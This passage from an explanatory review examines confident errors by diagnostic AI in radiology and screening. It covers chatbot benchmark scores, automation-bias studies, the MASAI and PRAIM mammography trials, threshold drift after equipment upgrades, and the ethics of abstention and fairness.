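| Gemini 3.0 Pro, programming interface | 57% |
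| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | 51% |
| Four trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The trainees' 45% is doubtful. The original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. No average of those figures can be as low as 45%, and weighting them by the number of cases gives 56%. If 56% is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro had roughly caught up with the trainees but not clearly passed them. In either case, the best model's score rose by more than 20 points in about three months.

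With only 50 cases and four people in each group, small differences mean little. The test also could not measure confidence, because the models were instructed to give a diagnosis without stating any uncertainty. Their written reasoning still contains some confident errors. GPT-5 missed one patient's ureterocele, a swelling at the lower end of the tube from the kidney. It confidently described many cysts in kidneys that looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

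### Credit for saying "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, measures confidence directly. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the researchers gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, and could say "I don't know". A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong high-confidence answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

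The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 for each case. If a fully confident answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10.$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$, the probability of being correct, is above 0.5, so a model should say "I don't know" when its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose two models each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly, giving both an ordinary accuracy of 50%. If one guesses confidently and wrongly on the other 100, it scores zero points, while the other scores 1,000 by saying "I don't know" on those cases.

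The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap was much smaller on raw accuracy, where Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Of the models, Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a person. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine did worse. They answered almost every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers calculated that several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less.

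The radiologists earned less than half of the available points, so they also made errors or had doubts. Gueta (2026), in Ynet's *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (in Hebrew), reports an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident. A fair comparison therefore has to count confident errors by both radiologists and classifiers.

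If the lower confidence levels simply carry smaller gains and losses, the scoring rule rewards readers for exaggerating their confidence. A reader who is 60% sure would expect 2 points from claiming full confidence and only 1 from claiming half. The score is therefore a better test of whether readers know when to abstain than of how well calibrated they are.

These results are also a poor guide to how often a model would be wrong in everyday practice, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases. They don't apply directly to classifiers either, because a chatbot's stated confidence is part of the text it generates, whereas a classifier calculates its confidence from its class scores. The group at Ashoka University in India that runs the test has announced a full scientific paper and plans to keep adding new models, so the ranking is likely to soon be out of date.

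### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

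| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The effect sizes were between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so the differences were large compared with the variation between readers. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the system suggested too high a category, the average bias towards its suggestion was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

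The experiment compares right AI suggestions with wrong ones, but has no comparison with unaided reading. Right suggestions may have raised the scores in the first column, and if so, the differences overstate the harm from wrong ones. Some wrong categories may also only change how soon a patient returns for another scan, rather than lead to a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the system was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate.

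People may defer to wrong advice from any source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

### Mistakes made by real software

Other researchers have tested radiologists using errors made by real software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial program and once without it. In ten of the scans, the program had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm.

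Without the program, the three least experienced readers rated an aneurysm as certainly absent in 19 of 30 readings of these normal vessels. With it, they did so in only 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program. All three specialised in brain imaging, which may matter more than their years of practice.

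The program also raised the share of aneurysms that readers found from 88% to 97% overall, and from 69% to 100% among inexperienced readers. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Inexperienced readers' assessments led to more unnecessary follow-up, but this is often a reasonable trade-off because a missed aneurysm can burst.

The study did not measure the reverse problem, in which both the program and the reader miss an aneurysm. The readers' comments suggest this is a risk, because many assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little and worried little about what it might overlook. Two radiologists also said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked vessel for legal reasons, even if they doubted the finding.

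In a larger experiment in lung pathology, wrong advice from a very accurate program rarely did damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases both with and without AI. In 5,264 assisted readings, the program's prediction was wrong 120 times, or 2.3%. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer as the program in 93 of those readings, but this figure overstates automation bias because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings changed from a right diagnosis to the program's wrong one, while 477 changed from wrong to right.

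*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched a wrong suggestion. Applied to the lung trial, that rule would add the 81 shared errors and raise the count from 12 to 93. However, a reader and a model can make the same error because the case is hard, even if the model didn't influence the reader.

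The lung trial is less reassuring about the cases where a person could have caught the error. In the 120 readings where the program's prediction was wrong, unassisted pathologists were right at most 39 times. The program turned 12 of these correct diagnoses into wrong ones, which is at least 31%. The total harm was small because the program was seldom wrong, so it would not stay small at a new hospital where a program makes many more errors.

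*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) tested inexperienced doctors on children's X-rays and found a closer balance between benefit and harm. The software led them to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to change 1.5% from right to wrong. The number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100.

### Readers who ignore good advice

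Doctors who reject wrong AI advice aren't always showing good judgement, because they may reject correct advice too. In an online experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%) where the AI was wrong. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

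After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists therefore changed 82 correct answers to wrong ones and 139 wrong answers to correct ones. They kept another 1,245 wrong answers even though the AI's advice was correct. They were well protected against a confident error, but mainly because they paid little attention to the AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, treats this rejection of machine advice as the opposite of automation bias. A study that measures only one of these problems can make a group of readers look better than it is.

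### Showing the machine's confidence

One proposed remedy is to display the machine's confidence so that readers know when to check its answer. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output (Medical Xpress, 2023). *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found young pathologists the most vulnerable to wrong advice. It also recommends confidence measurements, but says that their effect on training would need a dedicated long-term study.

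*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined how doctors use AI to look for disease in the oesophagus. When doctors wrongly changed their minds to follow bad advice, their confidence tended to be low, and the AI's output was often unstable on the same cases. Showing them this instability might have warned them, but the researchers did not test that.

A 2024 experiment with chest X-rays varied the confidence that doctors saw. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* reports that 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, received right and wrong suggestions from a simulated tool. The tool's confidence was either high (80% to 94%) or low (65% to 79%), according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Its explanations also varied in specificity with the confidence level, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of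 the two.

In a more recent study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in August 2026 and reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases. They first worked alone and then, according to the company RT Medical, with one of two language models assigned at random. One model was right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%. The better model had a large advantage because it received descriptions of the images written by radiologists, while the weaker one received only the images.

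The researchers report odds ratios, which measure how many times higher the odds of an outcome are when a factor increases. Higher model confidence was associated with 3.82 times the odds of a successful interaction between reader and model, and greater reader expertise with 2.06 times the odds. The first result does not prove that readers used the model's confidence well, because confident answers may have been correct more often or the cases may have been easier.

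A better-written rationale made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise have accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to 42%. In one case, the model's rationale for the wrong tumour was convincing, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

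AI can also change a reader's confidence without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees read mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their BI-RADS category in 9.7%. If the AI gave the same wrong category as the trainee with high confidence, the trainee's extra confidence would make the shared error harder to catch. However, the study had no group that reread the mammograms without AI, and a second look alone might make people more confident.

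Showing radiologists a classifier's confidence scores probably helps most when its wrong answers have low scores. When a wrong answer has a high score, a radiologist who has learned to rely on high scores may be less likely to look again.

### Differences from daily practice

Experimental reading sessions usually contain an artificial mix of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this problem using equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas about one woman in a hundred or fewer has it in ordinary screening. Readers who keep finding disease may become more suspicious of every image, which could make them better at catching what a machine misses and worse at rejecting its false alarms.

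Machine errors are also more frequent in many experiments than in practice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, readers saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. At the lung program's error rate of 2.3%, a doctor reading 50 cases a day would see about one error a day, and a long run of correct answers might make it harder to notice. But a doctor who uses the same program for months may learn which mistakes it tends to make, and a single session is too short for that. It is also too short to detect slow changes, such as the loss of skill that researchers have reported in colonoscopy.

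Working radiologists often have earlier scans, a medical history and colleagues to consult, which can expose a wrong answer. They also face interruptions, a queue of patients and legal worries. Experiments could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well radiologists catch errors in practice, and the direction may differ between hospitals.

Planted errors are also a poor imitation of errors on unseen cases. An experimenter can attach a wrong label to an image that most radiologists would read correctly, whereas a disease too rare to appear in the training data may also be one the radiologist has seldom seen, so both the classifier and the radiologist could miss it. Paget's disease in the mock examination was an easier case for people, but the radiologists read the images without the product, and Shelmerdine and colleagues did not test how many would still have recognised the disease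 after seeing the product classify the pelvis as normal.

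## What has been seen in clinics and screening programmes

In studies of ordinary care, recent mammography software has helped radiologists find more cancers. But an earlier generation performed worse in practice than in tests, and a routine equipment upgrade has sharply changed the output of one modern program.

### Mammography software before deep learning

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first such product in 1998. It relied largely on features that programmers had designed. Early tests were promising, and in one from 2000, a program marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists used it on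 about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women screened at 43 US facilities, seven of which installed computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
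| Women called back who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |

The loss of specificity meant 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The gain in sensitivity could be due to chance.

In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues largely answered the objections that these radiologists were still learning to use CAD and mostly read film. They studied digital mammograms from 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Neither study randomised women, so the facilities that used CAD may have differed from the others, but if CAD had a large benefit, at least one of the studies would probably have shown it.

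The test from 2000 measured whether the software could mark an overlooked cancer, but not whether a busy radiologist, who sees false marks on many normal mammograms, would pay attention to the correct one.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's program for diabetic eye disease had a different problem. It often gave no answer. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, who can take ten weeks to reply. Google's program could in principle reply within ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the program.

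The program rejected images below a set quality, as a safeguard against unreliable answers. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images it was given. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected images showed no disease and that the trip was unnecessary. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs, and slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, the staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

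The program helped when it worked well, and Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own as "unstoppable" with it. The fieldwork shows how the program's abstentions burdened nurses and patients, but it did not examine accuracy, so it cannot show how many wrong diagnoses the quality rule prevented. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the team later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere.

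A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), used the program at nine Thai primary care sites and analysed 7,651 patients. The program detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image, and had almost the same specificity. The study excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph. It also gave a single figure, 31.5% of patients, for referrals due to disease, poor images or poor eyesight, so it is unclear how many people still travelled because of a bad photograph.

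### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. If the program confidently missed a cancer, therefore, only one radiologist could catch it instead of two.

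*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports figures of 6.4 and 5.0 for all the women, and 44% less reading for radiologists with AI.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more is not always a benefit. A better measure of missed disease is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports these results.

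| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly did. They did not show that AI lowers it, despite AusDoc's headline. Interval cancers occurred in 82 women with AI and 93 without, and a difference at least that large would appear in about 41% of such trials even if AI had no effect. There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48), but the researchers report this difference without testing it statistically.

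The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}=0.805.$$

If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, including any that would never have caused harm. The European position paper describes such overdiagnosis as unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since some small invasive cancers also grow very slowly. Results from the next screening round would help, because fewer cancers should appear in that round if the extra ones were found early.

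### The German study

PRAIM tested a different program under more varied conditions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The program, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal". Its "safety net" showed a warning if a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear. The warning appeared only after the radiologist's first reading, which limits automation bias.

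The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on the radiologists involved and the program's tag.

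| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More cancers were found with AI both before and after adjustment. The conclusion that this did not require more recalls depends on the adjustment, which reversed the difference in recall rates. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a placebo comparison, where the true effect should be zero, and found a 0.8% difference in cancer detection (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This supports the method, but the interval is too wide to rule out a moderate bias. Vara, the company that makes the program, is among the researchers' affiliations.

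PRAIM is unusual in reporting how many confident errors people caught. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the program had tagged "normal". The program's safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that a radiologist had initially passed over, about ten times as many. The count of 20 excludes any cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed, and the study has not yet reported interval cancers.

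Radiologists who worked without the AI software found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged "normal", or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when radiologists used it. The tag may have made radiologists less attentive. Alternatively, radiologists who noticed something odd may have switched to the other software to report it, which would have moved those cancers into the comparison group. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is barely larger than chance would explain.

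Both studies should also be judged against screening without AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, when two radiologists read each mammogram and screening detected only about 70% of cancers.

### What may explain the success

Several features of these programmes may have prevented the failures seen in external tests, but neither study was designed to separate the effects of those features.

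| Feature | What the studies tested |
|---|---|
| Screening population | Neither tried the program on another kind of patient. In PRAIM, detection rose by 12% to 23% in every group by age, breast density and screening round. |
| Familiar equipment | PRAIM included five manufacturers, but its subgroup results are not divided by manufacturer. |
| Human readers | Both kept at least one radiologist for every examination. PRAIM also simulated removing them from "normal" examinations. |
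| Local thresholds | The makers of Vara set its thresholds on German images. Nobody compared them with thresholds from elsewhere. |

In PRAIM's simulation, no radiologist read the examinations tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This suggests that radiologists added little on those examinations while the program was working as intended. It is weak evidence for no longer having radiologists read them, because radiologists may matter most when a change in equipment makes the tags unreliable.

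*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, found that AI was associated with 20% fewer recalls in a Danish programme and 13% more in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to how each programme set its threshold and resolved disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. Screening programmes differ in many other ways, so these results alone cannot confirm that explanation.

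### When the equipment changed

Researchers in north-east Scotland tested the effect of equipment directly by running a commercial program on 55,916 stored screening examinations. With the threshold its maker supplied, the program would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, so it still ranked the women well. Its maker had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including those of the manufacturer used in Scotland, but nobody had previously evaluated it on this model of machine.

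The maker then set a new threshold using local images. When the researchers plotted recalls by month, they saw a sudden rise on each of four machines, at different dates, although the AI program had not changed. Using information stored in the image files, they traced the rises to an upgrade of the mammography machines' own software.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
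|---|---|---|
| AI program | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrade did not noticeably affect the human readers. With a separate threshold for each software version, the program's recall rate fell to 13.0%. It then flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86.1% for the first reader, although it still recalled more than twice as many women. Setting the first local threshold required 200 confirmed cancers. At this service's rate of about eight per 1,000 women, a clinic would need to screen 25,000 women to find that many, and a software upgrade could immediately make the threshold obsolete.

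A similar problem arose in a live test in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography program on stored images from 115,973 women, where it found more cancers than the first human reader (9.33 against 7.54 per 1,000). They then ran it in the background on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites, without its answers affecting anyone's care.

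The researchers reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks. They could not yet check the diagnoses, so they used recalls as a substitute.

| | AI recall rate at first | Human first reader | AI recall rate after a new threshold | Human first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The original thresholds came from images about eight years old, and newer machines are one likely reason for the change. In the stored images, the program had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model and 6.3% of those examined on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers' habits and the mix of patients had also changed, so the silent run cannot isolate the effect of the machines. The program's AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 in both the stored and the live images, which again suggests that the problem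 was the threshold rather than the program's ranking.

In both places, the program raised too many alarms, which staff would have noticed quickly in practice. A change that lowered every score would be harder to notice, because recalls and radiologists' workload would fall, and the missed cancers would appear only months or years later. In the Scottish service, the first reader's monthly recall rate varied between 2.5% and 7.9%, so a moderate fall in a program's rate could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

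Updating the AI program can also change its output. In *Performance across different versions*, the older version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. This looks like an improvement, provided that the newer version did not also give the highest score to many more healthy women. A programme that sends only the highest scores to two radiologists would need to check that before installing the update. For retinal screening, *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* notes that performance depends on the camera, which is why regulators tend to specify the camera model.

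### Incident reports and product recalls

In 2023 David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices that companies, hospitals and others had reported to the FDA between 2015 and 2021. About 82% involved problems with the data that went into the device, such as poor images. About 16% involved actual harm to a patient. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm.

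Product recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a device, show a similar pattern. Researchers including Tinglong Dai reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason, with 109 recalls, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation. Companies therefore find and correct some wrong outputs. However, the figures cover many kinds of device, and a measurement error in a scanner is different from a classifier's failure to recognise a disease.

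Neither source can provide an error rate, because the number of times each device was used is unknown. A low number of reports may mean that a device is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that nobody reports its mistakes.

Silent errors are especially likely to be missing from incident reports. A crashed program or a distorted image is obvious at once, but to report a silent error, someone has to discover that the diagnosis was wrong, remember that software was involved and suspect that it contributed. If a program classifies a mammogram as normal, a radiologist agrees and doctors find a cancer 18 months later, the doctors may reasonably assume that the cancer grew quickly or that the radiologist overlooked it. Every screening test misses some cases, so a hospital may not see an isolated miss as unusual enough to report.

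### Colonoscopy without the tool

Routine use of the software may also affect how well doctors work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer, on the live video. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced.

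Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the program and become less attentive without it. This is plausible, but the study was observational and other things may have changed too. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Even with the program's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate without it. That could mean that the doctors'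 skill had declined, that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the figures varied by chance.

A randomised study could distinguish between these explanations by having some doctors use AI for months and others not at all, then testing both groups without it. The answer matters for unfamiliar cases, because a doctor who has stopped searching the image independently is less likely to notice what a program misses. Colonoscopy involves watching video, so the size of the effect may not be the same for X-rays or mammograms.

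### Looking for a rare miss

A randomised trial is the best way to measure whether a program helps on average, because the two groups differ only by chance and in how radiologists read their images. Its result applies to the equipment, threshold and patients in the trial. Surveillance can detect later changes, as it did in London and Scotland, but a rise or fall in recalls does not show whether patients are better or worse off. Both methods use totals, which a few cases of a rare disease hardly change.

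Suppose one woman in 20,000 has an unusual cancer that a program always scores as harmless. Among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group, two or three would have it. Even if the radiologists missed all these cancers too, the number of interval cancers would rise only from 82 to about 85. The recall rate would change by at most 0.005 percentage points. A local service that screens 10,000 women a year would see such a case about once every two years, among some 15 interval cancers a year.

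A screening programme can search for these misses directly by tracing each interval cancer back to the earlier mammogram and the score the software gave it. A low score does not prove an error, because the cancer may not have been visible yet. The Scottish researchers therefore had radiologists review the earlier images. Of the interval cancers they reviewed, 56 had shown no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, and the software had still flagged 15 of these. Only three had been clearly visible, and the software had flagged all three.

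Three cases are far too few to show how often the program misses a visible cancer. Pooling reviews from a whole country would provide more cases, if every service stored the program's score, its version and the machine's software version with each image. Eisemann and colleagues plan a follow-up after two to three years, which should include women whose radiologists rejected a safety-net warning. Even a thorough review of this kind finds a missed cancer only after it has been diagnosed in some other way.

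## Why confident errors are an ethical concern

Any wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient, but confident errors are a particular concern mainly because they remove the warning that might have made a doctor look again. This is most likely to happen to patients unlike the training population, who may not know that nobody has tested the classifier on people like them. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the result. These are good reasons to test and restrict classifiers, but weaker reasons to refuse them, because doctors also make confident errors and some patients have no specialist nearby.

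### Losing the warning

A confident error looks the same on screen as a confident correct answer, so a busy doctor has no reason to check it more closely. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare this with ordinary practice, where a doctor asks a colleague about an unusual case. They argue that medical models need an equivalent option, an "I don't know" output that refers the case to a person. Four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

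An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether a network flags its errors as uncertain. Two networks each classify 1,000 unfamiliar cases and get 100 wrong. The first flags 80% of its errors, and the second flags 10%. Doctors review only the flagged cases and catch 90% of the errors among them, so they miss 28 of the first network's errors and 91 of the second's.

| | First network | Second network |
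|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors flagged as uncertain | 80 | 10 |
| Flagged errors that doctors catch | 72 | 9 |
| Errors that reach patients | 28 | 91 |

Both networks are 90% accurate, but more than three times as many errors reach patients with the second. If a network makes $E$ errors and flags a share $r$ of them, and doctors catch a share $q$ of those, then $E(1-rq)$ errors reach patients. Better reviewers would hardly help the second network, because 90 errors would still reach patients even if doctors caught every flagged one. To match the first network, the second would have to make only about 31 errors in 1,000 cases.

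The obvious objection is that warnings are expensive. The first network might also flag 300 of its 900 right answers, which would leave doctors with 380 cases to review, and they would sometimes overturn a correct diagnosis. Kompa and colleagues describe a way to weigh this cost. A right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs some amount $\alpha$ in between. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected cost of giving it is $1-p$, so the network should abstain when

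$$p<1-\alpha.$$

If a radiologist can look at the image within the hour, $\alpha$ might be 0.05, and the network should abstain whenever its confidence is below 95%. If the patient would wait ten weeks for a specialist, $\alpha$ might be 0.4, and the threshold falls to 60%. A hospital can therefore choose how cautious the network is, but only if $p$ is accurate. A wrong answer at 99% confidence passes both thresholds, so a hospital that pays for many more reviews may still not catch the network's most confident errors.

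Some of these errors may be detectable because the prediction changes when the model is retrained on resampled data. Kompa and colleagues trained simple heart disease models on 1,000 resampled versions of one dataset. The standard deviation of the predicted risk was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for another. Kompa and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the second patient before making a decision. Like disagreement within an ensemble, this variation can signal a possible error even when confidence is high, unless every version has learned the same shortcut.

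Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) write in *Generalization* that abstention is also the remedy bioethicists currently propose for poor generalisation, but that few technical solutions work yet. The trials of detectors and abstention support this. The argument from harm is sound, but the remedy is only partly available.

### Who bears the errors

Networks often do worse on groups with few images in the training data. The fairness argument is that these patients are also often the least able to get a second opinion, which multiplies their disadvantage. In a hypothetical example, a network is wrong about 5% of patients at a city hospital that resembles its training hospitals, and about 15% at a remote clinic that does not. If the hospital's radiologists catch half of the errors and the clinic's only nurse catches a tenth, uncaught errors affect 2.5% of the hospital's patients and 13.5% of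 the clinic's. The clinic's error rate is three times the hospital's before staff review and more than five times the hospital's after it.

In *Generalisability through local validation*, a commentary on a South Korean network that detects tilted optic discs in short-sighted eyes, Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn that leaving out regions with little medical data may perpetuate global health inequity. *Big Data Analytics and the Struggle for Equity in Health Care* (2020) notes that even with representative data, patients with unusual variants of a disease can receive worse predictions if developers ignore the variety within the population.

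One objection to demanding equal accuracy is that it would hurt the people it is meant to protect. A clinic with no specialist may do better with a network that is wrong 15% of the time than without one. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, argue that networks trained on sufficiently diverse data could reduce health inequality. They also defend networks that work better for disadvantaged groups than for others, which standard statistical measures would count as unfair.

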